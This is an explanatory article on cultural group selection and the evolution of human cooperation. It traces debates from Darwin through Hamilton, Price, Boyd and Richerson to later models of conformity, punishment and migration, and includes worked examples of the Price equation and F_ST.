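# Cultural group selection: competition between groups and the evolution of human cooperation

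## Darwin's tribes and the case against group selection, 1871–1975

Cultural group selection is a theory about how humans came to cooperate in large numbers. Groups differ in traits that their members learn from one another, and some groups survive, grow, attract newcomers or are imitated more often than others. When the traits cause these differences in success, the traits of the more successful groups become more common. This change is called cultural group selection. The traits that matter most are norms and institutions. A norm is a socially learned rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, usually backed by approval or sanction. An institution is a connected set of norms that organizes some part of social life, such as marriage, raiding or courts.

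The theory took shape in the 1980s, but the problem it addresses is much older. People fight beside strangers, pay into common funds and keep rules even when none of their relatives stand to gain. Much of this looks like altruism in the biologist's sense, meaning behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness (roughly, the number of offspring it leaves) and raises the fitness of others. Some models use money or another payoff instead of fitness. Altruism invites free-riders, who benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Within any single group free-riders do better than cooperators, since a village wall protects everyone inside it, whether or not they helped to build it. If those who do better leave more children, or attract more imitators, free-riding should spread until nobody cooperates.

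Two familiar explanations account for some human cooperation: people help their kin, and they help those who will help them back. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, argued that neither is sufficient. Favouring kin cannot explain cooperation among strangers unless people mistake strangers for relatives, and they can evidently tell the difference, because people everywhere treat their kin better than others. Reciprocity works well between two partners who meet repeatedly. In the models Henrich reviewed, it does not work well in groups of more than about ten, where withholding help from one shirker also hurts everyone who did their share. Competition between groups therefore remains a candidate explanation, and Darwin had already proposed it.

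### Darwin's difficulty

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin imagined two tribes living in the same country. If one had more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members, who warned each other of danger and defended one another, then other things being equal it would conquer its neighbour. In time a tribe with even more of these qualities would conquer the victor, and so the qualities would slowly spread through the world. Darwin emphasised trust, arguing that disciplined soldiers beat an undisciplined crowd chiefly because each man has confidence in his comrades.

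He then raised the objection himself, asking how so many people within one tribe came to have such qualities in the first place. The bravest men go to the front, so on average more of them die. A man ready to die rather than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". Darwin therefore thought it hardly probable that the survival of the fittest within a tribe could increase the number of such men.

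His answer was tentative, and he admitted that the circumstances were too complex to trace clearly. He suggested that as people learned to foresee consequences, each would notice that help usually brings help in return, and from this "low motive" might acquire the habit of helping. Darwin considered praise and blame much more powerful. Someone with no deep instinct for sacrifice might still risk his life for glory and excite the same wish in others, and his example might do his tribe far more good than having children who took after him. This resembles cultural transmission, because the trait spreads by example and doesn't depend on the hero's offspring, but Darwin drew no firm line between what people inherit and what they learn. He thought that habits followed for many generations probably become hereditary, but he did not develop the idea further.

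After accounting for the virtues within a tribe, Darwin returned to competition between tribes. A high standard of morality gives a man and his children little or no advantage over other members of the tribe, but it gives the tribe an immense advantage over its rivals, "and this would be natural selection". The evidence for this was thin. Darwin wrote that tribes had supplanted other tribes at all times, and he counted the expansion of "civilised" nations over "barbarous" ones as another example, using terms that ranked peoples. He found it very difficult to judge why one particular tribe had succeeded and another had not. He had identified a conflict between two pressures, one acting within tribes and the other between them, but he offered none of the arithmetic needed to find out which was stronger.

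### Wynne-Edwards and his critics

Many later biologists were less careful than Darwin, explaining behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species without asking whether free-riders would undo it. W. D. Hamilton, the English biologist who did as much as anyone to change this, complained that almost the whole field had "stampeded" where Darwin went cautiously or not at all. The blog post *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) reproduces the passage.

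Vero Wynne-Edwards, a biologist working in Scotland, made the most ambitious case for the group view in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He claimed that animal populations evolve to avoid overexploiting their resources, and that a wide range of social behaviour exists to regulate their numbers. According to Prosocial World's essay series *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he knew that less prudent individuals might gain at the expense of restrained ones, but thought that selection between groups easily overcame selection within them.

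Suppose a bird could rear four chicks in a lean year but lays only two eggs, which leaves more food for the colony. Colonies of such birds may well outlast colonies that strip their feeding grounds. But if a bird that lays four eggs joins the colony, her chicks eat as well as any others, there are twice as many of them, and they also grow up to lay four eggs. For restraint to survive, colonies of four-egg birds must die out faster than four-egg birds take over the restrained colonies. But colonies may die out only once in many generations, while the birds breed every spring.

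John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, considered how far Wynne-Edwards's claim was likely to be true. He imagined mice living in haystacks. A single fertilized female founds the colony in each stack, her descendants breed there for some generations, and then all the mice scatter, mate and settle new stacks. Timid mice make a stack more productive, but aggressive mice take over any stack that contains both types. Timidity can last only if enough stacks start without aggressive mice and then send out many more colonists than the rest, and Maynard Smith doubted that these conditions are common in nature. In an interview for Web of Stories, he later recalled a long talk in Oxford with David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. They agreed that Wynne-Edwards's ideas and a paper by "this chap, Hamilton" were both interesting, but that only Hamilton was right. That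 evening they came up with the term "kin selection" to distinguish Hamilton's idea from Wynne-Edwards's.

The American biologist George C. Williams made the broader attack in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He insisted that a trait can help a group without having evolved for that reason. A herd of fast deer is a fast herd, but each deer runs to save itself, and selection among individual deer fully explains the herd's speed. A group-level adaptation, by contrast, is a group trait that exists because it helped earlier groups compete. Williams held that biologists should not invoke adaptation at a higher level than the evidence requires, and he found almost no evidence that required adaptation at the group level. Henrich, who defends a form of group selection, grants that Williams "quite appropriately laid waste" to a naive version of the idea, but complains that a generation of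 biologists and anthropologists then learned to scorn every other version too.

### Hamilton's rule

The critics also had an alternative to explanations based on the good of the group. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) asked what happens to a gene that makes its carrier help others but lowers the carrier's own fitness. The gene spreads if the net effect of the help is to add genes to the next generation among which this gene is more common than in the population as a whole. Help given to relatives can meet this condition because they are more likely than average to carry the same gene. If help is instead given at random, carriers and non-carriers benefit equally and the helper still loses fitness, so the gene does not spread.

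Relatedness, written *r*, measures this extra chance. It is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings, one eighth for cousins, and zero for two individuals who are no more alike than any two members of the population. In the usual modern notation, Hamilton's rule is that altruism spreads when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the fitness that the altruist loses and *B* the fitness that the recipient gains. Hamilton put it as a ratio: the gain must be more than 1/*r* times the loss, so more than twice the loss for a brother and more than four times for a half-brother. An animal that acted on the rule would give its life for more than two brothers, but not for fewer. Birch and Okasha (2015) repeat the quip, which tradition ascribes to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, about laying down one's life for two brothers or eight cousins.

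A year later Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, generalized the rule into a method of accounting for selection, called inclusive fitness. To calculate an individual's inclusive fitness, one takes the offspring it actually produces, removes the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, and adds its own effects on those neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness, *r*. Hamilton proved that in his model, so long as individuals confer benefits on their neighbours, selection always raises the population's average inclusive fitness. He also saw that relatives need not recognize one another for selection to favour helping them. Where animals hardly move from their birthplace (he called such populations "viscous"), neighbours are usually kin, and he expected generosity to be most common there.

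The rule does not easily explain human cooperation among strangers, because when *r* is close to zero, no ordinary benefit makes up for the cost. Hamilton applied the rule to the warning cries of birds, which help any neighbour within earshot. He concluded that they should arise only where the risk to the caller is very slight and the average neighbour is not too distantly related. An army of strangers meets neither condition, since its soldiers face serious danger and are barely related.

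In the same 1963 letter, Hamilton addressed a model of Haldane's that came close to putting Darwin's argument in mathematical form. In 1932 Haldane had supposed that a tribe grows faster the more altruists it contains. He showed that the number of altruists can then rise at first, if they are common enough to begin with and each loses little enough compared with what the tribe gains. He thought tribes might be so small that a single mutant would nearly be enough. Hamilton replied that the altruists' share of each tribe falls from the first generation, and that their number must eventually fall too. The only way he could see to prevent this was to reshuffle the tribes periodically so that the altruists were again concentrated in a few of them, an idea he credited Haldane with hinting at.

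### The Price equation

George Price, an American who came late to genetics and worked at University College London, derived a formula that made it possible to compare Darwin's two pressures on one scale. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, showed that the formula applies to selection of almost any kind. Leaving chance aside, the change in a gene's frequency over a generation equals the covariance between individuals' number of offspring and the gene's frequency in those individuals, divided by the mean number of offspring. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if carriers of the gene tend to have more offspring than others, and negative if they tend to have fewer.

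Price's equation can be applied to more than genes. Price gave the example of a college course. If students' chances of passing depend on their IQ, and their IQ does not change during the course, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. Because the equation is this general, anthropologists were later able to apply it to norms. Price noted that group selection needed more complex mathematics, and he extended the method in 1972.

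In the version for groups, which Henrich derives step by step, one applies the formula twice, first to whole groups and then to the individuals inside each group. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the result is

mean fitness × change in the trait's frequency = Cov(group fitness, group frequency) + average of Cov(individual fitness, individual trait) within groups

where a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. For altruism the between-group term is positive, because groups with more altruists grow faster, and the within-group term is negative, because altruists do worse than the free-riders beside them. Each term also depends on how much variation there is for selection to act on. If all groups have the same mixture, the between-group term is zero however useful altruism may be. The equation is an identity, true by the definition of its terms, so no one can use it to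 prove that group selection ever mattered in nature. It does tell a biologist what to measure.

An example with two groups of equal size illustrates both terms. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 10. Each cooperator loses 1, and every member of a group, including free-riders, gains 3 times the proportion of cooperators in that group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% |
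| Benefit to each member | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Fitness of a free-rider | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mean fitness of the group | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Cooperators a generation later | 78.6% | 18.5% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole. Mean fitness is 11 overall and 0.6 higher in group A, where the share of cooperators is 0.3 above the overall 50%. Group B is equally far below on both measures. The between-group term is therefore 0.6 × 0.3, or +0.18. Inside each group the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by 1, so the within-group term is −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.02. Dividing by the mean fitness of 11 gives about 0.002, so cooperators rise from 50% to about 50.2% of the population.

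The standard measure of how far groups differ is F_ST, the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. It runs from 0, when the groups are alike, to 1, when each group is uniform and the groups differ. In the example, the variance between groups is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36. With costs and benefits of this simple kind, the Price equation reduces to the rule that cooperation spreads if the benefit times F_ST exceeds the cost. Here the benefit times F_ST is 3 × 0.36, or 1.08, and the cost is 1, so the example narrowly meets this condition.

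This is Hamilton's rule with F_ST in place of *r*. In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group where 68% cooperate, and the average free-rider in one where 32% do. The difference is again 0.36. Cooperating lowers an individual's own fitness, but cooperators tend to live in more cooperative groups, so their average fitness is 11.04, compared with 10.96 for free-riders.

If the two groups keep growing without mixing, the advantage does not last. Repeating the calculation shows the cooperators' share rising slowly to about 50.7% by the fifth generation. By then free-riders have multiplied inside group A and F_ST has fallen to about 0.325. Three times that is less than 1, so the share begins to fall, eventually towards zero. Hamilton had made this objection to Haldane's tribes.

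### Hamilton's second look at groups

Hamilton came back to the matter in 1975, with Price's equation in hand, in a chapter called *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man*. He took as his starting point the difficulty over courage and self-sacrifice that Darwin had left open, and the result was kinder to group selection than his letter of 1963. Razib Khan, in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a magazine article that borrows the chapter's title, goes through the algebra. An altruist gives up *k* units of fitness and adds *K* units to the rest of its group. At maturity everyone scatters and joins a new group. If the new groups form at random, altruism declines at a rate that depends on *k* and not at all on *K*, since the gifts fall on altruists and egoists in proportion to their numbers. If like tends to join like, so that the members of a group are correlated to a degree *F*, altruism spreads when

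*K*/*k* > 1/*F*

or in other words when the benefit times *F* exceeds the cost. That is the rule of the worked example. (An altruist there also gets back a little of its own gift, which in a large group hardly matters.)

The algebra is the same whatever produces the correlation, and Hamilton wrote that kinship is "just one way" of getting it. Henrich illustrates the point with other cases. If 80% of those whom an altruist helps are its full siblings and the rest are unrelated, the association is about 0.4. A gene that gave its carriers green beards and made them help only others with green beards would have an association of 1, until a mutant grew the beard but didn't help. Similar fakes can exploit every kind of association, including kinship. Any proposed explanation of altruism therefore has to show what maintains the association, and Henrich complains that modellers often assume the answer.

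Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the chapter. Richard Dawkins quoted the line about the stampede to suggest that Hamilton rejected group selection, while Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson cited the chapter as evidence that he had come to accept it. *Hamilton on group/kin selection* offers a better reading, in which Hamilton saw inclusive fitness as the general theory and kin selection, group selection and reciprocity as special cases of it. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, likewise treats the equation as a basis for both kin and group selection, though researchers later disputed whether the two ways of accounting always agree. When Hamilton discussed humans, he wrote less about kindness within groups than about xenophobia and warfare, which selection between groups can also favour.

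### What migration does to genetic differences

The outcome then depends on how much groups differ, and genetically they usually differ very little because individuals move between them. Henrich takes the case most favourable to altruism, with one group entirely of altruists and another, of the same size, entirely of egoists, so that all the variation lies between the groups (F_ST = 1). If the groups exchange 5% of their members each generation, migration alone shifts practically all of that variation to within the groups in about forty generations, even if the egoists who arrive among the altruists gain nothing by it.

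Chance pulls the other way. Each generation carries only a sample of the genes of the one before, and small groups therefore drift apart. For a large set of groups that exchange migrants at random, the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out roughly where drift and migration balance:

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 4*Nm*)

Here *N* is the number of breeding individuals in a group and *m* is the fraction of them who are immigrants in each generation, so *Nm* is the number of immigrants per generation. One immigrant per generation is enough to hold F_ST down to 0.2. Five immigrants, for example 5% of a group of 100, hold it at 1/21, or just under 0.05. A single immigrant has the same effect in a band of thirty as in a tribe of three thousand, because the larger group drifts more slowly.

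Combined with the rule for altruism, these figures mean that the benefit must be more than 1 + 4*Nm* times the cost. That is more than five times the cost with one immigrant per generation and more than twenty-one times with five. To keep F_ST at the 0.36 of the worked example, where a benefit of three times the cost was barely enough, a group could take in no more than about one immigrant every two generations. These numbers are rough, because the formula is for a gene that selection does not affect and real populations do not mix at random. But they would have to be very far off for selection to favour altruism towards a whole tribe.

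Genetic group selection appears to be weak in humans too. Henrich points out that people in many small-scale societies marry in ways that mix the genes of different groups, and geneticists have found only small differences between such groups. The modellers he cites concluded that genetic group selection produces substantial altruism only where groups are very small, migration is quite low, and selection among groups is intense compared with selection within them. Most biologists expected this combination to be rare, and they came to regard group selection as possible in theory but weak in practice. The calculation supports their view for genes.

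The calculation, however, relies on the fact that migrants bring their genes with them. A woman who marries into the next valley passes on the genes she was born with, but she may adopt the local norms, her neighbours may punish her if she does not, and her children may copy the village rather than their mother. Migration could therefore erase genetic differences between groups while differences in norms persist, and researchers who later measured cultural F_ST did find it to be well above the genetic figure. But people can also copy a free-rider who prospers, and copying can take hours, whereas passing on genes takes a generation. Culture might then erase the differences between groups even faster than migration erases genetic ones. Whether cultural group selection avoids the result that undermined Darwin's argument about tribes depends on whom people choose to copy and what happens to those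 who break the rules.

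## Conformity and punishment keep groups different, 1982–1998

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two Californian researchers trained outside anthropology, examined whom people copy in a 1982 paper, and then at length in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They treated culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. A population has a stock of customs, skills and beliefs, and each person learns some of them by imitation and teaching. What happens to people when they act on what they have learned changes the stock that later people learn from. Researchers can track the frequency of a custom over time, much as geneticists track the frequency of a gene.

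Unlike genes, customs can come from neighbours, teachers and playmates as well as parents, and people choose whom to copy. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, list rules of thumb such as copying the successful, the prestigious or the majority. Because customs pass between people of the same age, they can spread like an infection even if they harm the people who hold them.

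Some evolutionists did not think a second system was necessary. The biologist Richard Alexander had written in 1979 that "cultural novelties do not replicate or spread themselves, even indirectly". In his view, they are passed on by people, who were themselves built by genes. Boyd and Richerson's 1982 paper appeared in the same journal issue as an invited critique, Flinn and Alexander's *Culture Theory* (1982). Flinn and Alexander suspected that some of the disagreement existed mainly in the investigators' minds, but they allowed that a few differences could be resolved only by showing that someone was wrong. Boyd and Richerson used a model to answer one question of that kind, whether copying alone can keep two groups different.

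### Copying the majority

Suppose 60% of a village follows some custom. A newcomer who copies a villager at random has a 60% chance of adopting it, and if everyone learns this way, the custom stays at 60%. Boyd and Richerson called this unbiased transmission. Under conformist transmission, people copy the majority more often than its share of the population, so the newcomer's chance is higher than 60% and the custom spreads.

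In their simplest version each learner observes three people chosen at random. If all three agree, she does as they do. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner would side with the majority two times in three, whereas a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + *D*/3. The number *D* measures the strength of conformity, from 0 (none) to 1 (she always joins the majority). Adding up the possible trios gives the custom's share in the next round, *p*′, from its present share, *p*:

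*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive when more than half the group follows the custom and negative when fewer do. With *D* = 0.5, a custom at 60% rises to 62.4% and a custom at 10% falls to 6.4%. If no other force acts, the group ends up uniform, and which custom wins does not depend on how good it is.

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, imagine neighbouring peoples with different ideas of the proper bride price, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. In each generation, 95% of people learn the local view and 5% learn the neighbours'. Henrich and Boyd say this mixing closes 5% of the gap between the groups per generation, but the correct figure is 10% because both groups move towards each other. In the table, everyone in group A favours a high price at first and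 nobody in group B does. Each round, the groups exchange 5% of their members, and then everyone copies, either without bias or with *D* = 0.5. The table gives the share of group A that favours the high price just after an exchange; the share in group B is 100% minus that figure.

| Exchanges so far | Share in A, unbiased copying | F_ST | Share in A, conformist copying | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
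| 1 | 95% | 0.81 | 95% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.35 | 89% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.12 | 88% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.01 | 87% | 0.56 |

Without conformity the groups are nearly alike after twenty rounds. With it they settle near 87% and 13%, where the copying restores in each round exactly what the exchange has removed. For two mirror-image groups that exchange a fraction *m* of their members, the balance lies at

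F_ST = 1 − 4*m*/(*D*(1 − 2*m*))

so more migration means a smaller difference, and with *D* = 0.5 the difference is gone at *m* = 0.10. In practice it would go sooner. Above an exchange of about 7%, the balance holds only while the groups remain perfect mirror images, and the slightest asymmetry tips both towards the same custom. Nor does conformity pull apart two groups that already share a majority, since each then moves towards the same uniformity. What it can do is preserve a difference that chance or history has produced. Even so, the contrast with genes is large: immigration of 5% into a group of 100 was enough to hold the genetic F_ST to about 0.05.

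The bride price example leaves out people's tendency to copy free-riders who prosper. If this copying removes *s* *p*(1 − *p*) from the cooperators' share each round, where *s* measures how strongly the free-riders' higher payoff attracts imitators, then cooperation still grows as long as *D*(2*p* − 1) is greater than *s*. With *D* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1, a group in which more than 60% cooperate will move towards full cooperation. If *s* exceeds *D*, no majority is large enough. Conformity alone can therefore protect cooperation that requires little sacrifice, but hardly cooperation that requires people to risk their lives.

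### Would conformity evolve, and do people have it?

Copying the majority can support the theory only if people actually do it, which raises the question of why natural selection would have favoured it. Boyd and Richerson's first answer was that habitats differ. Where people have had time to learn what works locally, the common behaviour is probably the right one, and a migrant does well to adopt it. The anthropologist John Tooby objected that when the environment changes, the majority's old behaviour is wrong, and conformity strong enough to keep groups different should also be strong enough to stop a better practice from spreading.

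Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations with Tooby's objection in mind. Each has two environments and two behaviours, and each behaviour improves survival in one of the environments. People learn partly from their own imperfect experience and partly by imitation. Some then migrate, and those with the wrong behaviour die more often. Genes determine both how much a person relies on imitation and how conformist that imitation is. At first, 99.99% of the population imitates nobody. Henrich and Boyd let selection run for 300,000 generations, and in most cases conformity evolved to nearly its maximum strength. In one series they varied the chance that the environment would change in a given generation, starting at 2%. Conformity stayed close to its maximum until that chance reached about 20%, and it collapsed only when the chance passed 40%.

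Tooby's objection fails in this model because people also learn for themselves. After the environment changes, individual experience soon makes the newly useful behaviour the more common one, and the majority is then a better guide than a person picked at random. Imitation fell from 67% of learning to 20% as the chance of change rose from 2% to 30%, but the imitation that remained was still strongly conformist. With at least a little migration, Henrich and Boyd found no case in which heavy reliance on imitation evolved without conformity.

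Selection in these simulations favours conformity because it helps individuals find the locally useful behaviour. Its effect on competition between groups is a by-product, as Richerson and colleagues acknowledge. The theory therefore avoids circular reasoning, since it need not assume group selection to explain the copying rule that makes group selection possible. But while the argument works well for learning which plants to eat, it gives less reason to expect people to conform when the common behaviour leaves them worse off and they can see free-riders doing better.

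The evidence from people is hard to interpret because social influence isn't always conformist transmission, in which a majority attracts more than its proportional share of followers. In the best-known experiments, run by Solomon Asch in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after everyone else in a group had given the same wrong answer aloud, and they agreed with the group about a third of the time. This shows social influence but not conformist transmission, since someone who copied a random member of a unanimous group would agree every time. To test for conformist transmission, an experimenter has to vary the size of the majority and check whether people follow it disproportionately.

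Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, looked for evidence of conformist copying outside the laboratory. New crops and techniques typically spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the number of adopters over time forms an S-shaped curve. Models in which people learn only from their own experience do not generally produce this curve, but models of biased copying do, especially if the copying is partly conformist. The curve is better evidence for biased copying in general than for conformity, because copying successful people also produces it, and a strongly conformist population would tend to reject a new technique while few people used it.

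Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas expressed the doubt most directly in *Are People Really Conformist-Biased?* (2009). They pointed out that social psychology offered little support for conformist bias. An established theory in that field predicts roughly the opposite, that the first few people who hold a view each have more influence than those who join later, which gives minorities more than their proportional weight. They designed an experiment to separate the two predictions, and its results favoured the established theory. In the recursion this corresponds to a negative *D*, so copying helps migration erase the difference between groups. Eriksson and Coultas concluded that researchers should study similarity within groups trait by trait and not assume a general bias.

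Other experimenters have found conformity. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, interprets the laboratory and field evidence as showing that people are conformist. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, interpret it as showing a mixture of conformity and copying the successful, with large differences between people. It seems safest to say that some people conform in some tasks. F_ST in the two-group example depends on *D*, so its value remains quite uncertain.

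### Punishment, "or anything else"

Groups can also stay different because their members punish people who break the group's norms. The Turkana herders of Kenya, for instance, punish men who desert a raiding party. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson worked out which behaviors such punishment can sustain.

Mesoudi uses a simple version of the arithmetic. Each cooperator pays a cost *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares. Cooperators also punish. If a share *p* of the group cooperates, a defector loses *vp* to punishment and a cooperator spends *u*(1 − *p*) on punishing, so the payoffs are

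cooperator: 1 + *bp* − *c* − *u*(1 − *p*)

defector: 1 + *bp* − *vp*

Cooperators do better once their share exceeds

*p** = (*c* + *u*)/(*v* + *u*)

With *c* = 0.2, *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.5, the threshold is 50%. Defectors do worse than cooperators above it, so people who copy the successful will copy cooperators, but below it they will copy defectors. If a defector loses less from being punished than a cooperator loses from cooperating, the threshold is above 100% and cooperation cannot last.

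The benefit *b* does not appear in the threshold because both types receive it, so it cancels. The norm would be just as stable if *b* were zero or if the practice harmed everyone, which is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes the words "anything else". Henrich and Boyd's examples include wearing uncomfortable neckties, charging an entrenched enemy under fire and eating the brains of dead relatives. Punishment explains how a group can keep to a norm, but not why so many norms are useful.

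Punishment also creates a second-order free-rider problem. People who cooperate but don't punish avoid being punished and still benefit from the public good that punishers provide, without losing anything by punishing. If they become common, defectors go unpunished and cooperation fails. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishing can increase at first where a punisher personally gains more from making others cooperate than they lose by punishing, but it never gets beyond a modest frequency. Mesoudi assumes that the problem has been solved and leaves non-punishing cooperators out.

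Boyd and Richerson's 1992 solution was to extend the norm to punishment itself. People punish defectors, and they also punish anyone who fails to punish, including those who fail to punish the non-punishers. If everyone else behaves like this, each person does best by doing the same. The argument is sound, but Henrich and Boyd doubted that real people keep up such an endless chain, and in 2001 they proposed that a little conformity could cut it short. When nearly everyone in a group cooperates, punishers seldom have to act. With Mesoudi's numbers and 2% defectors, punishing lowers a person's payoff by 0.002, a hundredth as much as cooperating does. Punishing people who failed to punish is needed even less often, so it lowers the payoff even less. At some step in the chain, the gain from not punishing is so small that even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Conformity may therefore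 be strong enough to sustain the punishment that keeps people cooperating, even though it is too weak to sustain cooperation directly.

Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles published another solution in 2010, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*. In their model, punishers wait until enough others are ready to join in, so nobody has to bear the burden alone. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), Krasnow, Delton and colleagues went further and denied that the problem requires group selection. Their model allowed punishers to act only some of the time, punished free-riders to start cooperating, and people to belong to several overlapping groups. Under those assumptions, selection on individuals was enough to produce both punishment and cooperation. If they are right, competition between groups is not needed to explain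 why people punish, though it could still help explain which norms they enforce.

### Choosing between stable norms

Without punishment, altruism declines inside every group, and competition between groups has to outpace that decline. With punishment, using the payoffs above and *b* = 1, each member of a group where everyone cooperates gets 1.8, and a lone defector would get about 1.5. In a group where everyone defects, each member gets 1, and a lone cooperator would get about 0.7. Nobody in either group gains by deviating alone, so selection inside each group pushes it back towards its own norm. This keeps the groups different, and the cooperative group is much better off.

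Competition between such groups is a form of equilibrium selection, because it determines which of several self-enforcing norms becomes common. The cooperators are not altruists by the definition used so far, since they would do worse by defecting, although punishers are still slightly altruistic if the second-order problem remains unsolved. Williams's objections to group selection therefore have much less force here. According to Richerson and colleagues, nearly all evolutionary biologists would agree that group selection is likely to matter where social life has several stable outcomes, though most doubt that it can produce altruism. Losing groups need not die out physically. Their members can scatter and adopt the norms of the groups that absorb them, which would ruin genetic group selection but not cultural group selection.

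Henrich and Boyd also considered explanations for group differences that involve neither conformity nor punishment. Environment does not explain every difference. The Machiguenga and the Yora live in overlapping parts of the Peruvian Amazon with the same technology, yet the Machiguenga live in single families or small clusters and never raid, while the Yora share large communal houses and raid the Machiguenga. Another possibility is that each group has found its own good solution and cannot easily switch. European shipwrights built around a heavy keel and Chinese shipwrights around bulkheads, and neither adopted the other's hull after they met, because each design depended on its own skills and suppliers. Henrich and Boyd accepted this for ships but doubted that it explained why people in New Guinea did not put feathers on their arrows, a small and useful change that coastal groups had probably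 seen for centuries. They regarded all these processes as compatible with conformity, and admitted that nobody had yet worked out how much each contributes.

### How much newcomers must change

Boyd and Richerson had shown that conformity can keep groups different, but not how much conformity is needed. Mesoudi set out to find how much it takes at real rates of migration. His first model has five groups, each with its own custom, so F_ST starts at 1. In each step, a fraction *m* of the whole population moves at random. Then everyone, migrant or not, observes a few people in their current group, with an extra tendency *a* to adopt the most common custom among them. Mesoudi calls this change in the migrants acculturation. In earlier models, people copied before they moved, so migrants had no chance to adapt.

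Without conformity, all differences between groups vanish within about 300 steps if 1% of people migrate each step, within 30 if 10% do, and within 10 if 30% do. Fairly weak conformity prevents this. If 10% migrate and each person observes five others, a conformity strength of *a* = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 keeps F_ST at around 0.35, well above the 0.1 that Mesoudi takes as a reasonable benchmark for real cultural differences. At 1% migration, *a* = 0.02 is enough to preserve differences. At 30% migration, no differences survive if learners observe only three others, however conformist they are. Above 50%, differences vanish regardless of how conformist learners are or how many people they observe. Acculturation also weakens when migrants learn mainly from one another.

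For cooperation, the outcome is closer to all or nothing. In Mesoudi's second model, a single cooperative group draws migrants from a surrounding population of defectors, and draws more of them the better off it is. At a maximum migration rate of 10%, the strength of conformity, *a*, has to be about 0.4 to preserve cooperation. Weaker conformity speeds the loss of cooperation. Without conformity, cooperation takes several thousand steps to disappear, but with *a* = 0.1 it disappears in about a hundred, because once defectors are the majority, people conform to them. Copying successful people also preserves cooperation if punishment is severe enough, so a society with effective courts may need little conformity.

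Real migrants do change, though seldom completely in one generation. In a study of four generations of migrants in the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway to the local norm by the second generation, and 23 of 26 had done so by the fourth. Second-generation British Bangladeshis had moved about halfway on measures of collectivism, but hardly at all in religiosity or contact with family. Mesoudi tentatively concludes that people acculturate fast enough to keep societies distinct, but acknowledges that the comparison is loose. A 50% shift in a population's average is a different quantity from *a*, and nobody has established that the migrants were copying majorities. They may have followed teachers or employers, or done what benefited them. Why they changed matters less for cultural group selection than for the theory of conformity, since any process that turns newcomers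 into locals will keep the groups distinct.

### Getting a new norm started

Conformity favours the more common behaviour, so it protects cooperation when most people cooperate and suppresses it when few do. Molleman and colleagues confirmed that, within a single group, enough conformity can make cooperation stable even where defectors earn more. They then divided a population of 1,000 into between 10 and 200 groups, started with one cooperator, and calculated the chance that cooperation would spread to the whole population. People in the model usually learned from their own group, by conforming or by copying successful members, and only occasionally copied someone from a more prosperous group.

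Molleman and colleagues compared conformity with random copying at the same frequency, and found that cooperation spread more easily with random copying over the whole range. They made the comparison because cooperation's chance of success rose with more conformity, but people who conform more often also spend less time copying successful defectors, which could alone explain the rise. Under conformity, a cooperator among defectors is under pressure to defect both because defectors are more successful and because there are more of them. Jorge Peña and colleagues had also found, in 2009, that conformity hinders cooperation in networks where a few people have far more contacts than the rest.

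Molleman and colleagues concluded that conformity hinders the evolution of cooperation, contrary to much of the literature. This is a fair conclusion for the case they modelled, where cooperation begins with one person and must spread through each new group from a single convert. Boyd and Richerson's argument starts later, with groups that already differ. In a companion study with other population structures, Molleman and colleagues found that conformity can promote cooperation when whole groups replace other groups, but that cooperation cannot evolve when cooperators have to spread one at a time. The effect of conformity therefore depends largely on how a norm spreads between groups. Conformity and punishment make a group hard to convert from within, whether its norm is good or bad.

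## How norms spread from group to group, 1995–2004

If conformity and punishment make a group's norms hard to change from within, a useful norm must spread between groups in one of three other ways. A group with the norm may defeat its neighbours, scatter them and settle their land. Some of the neighbours may join the group because life is better there, and adopt its norms. Or the neighbours may stay where they are and copy what they see.

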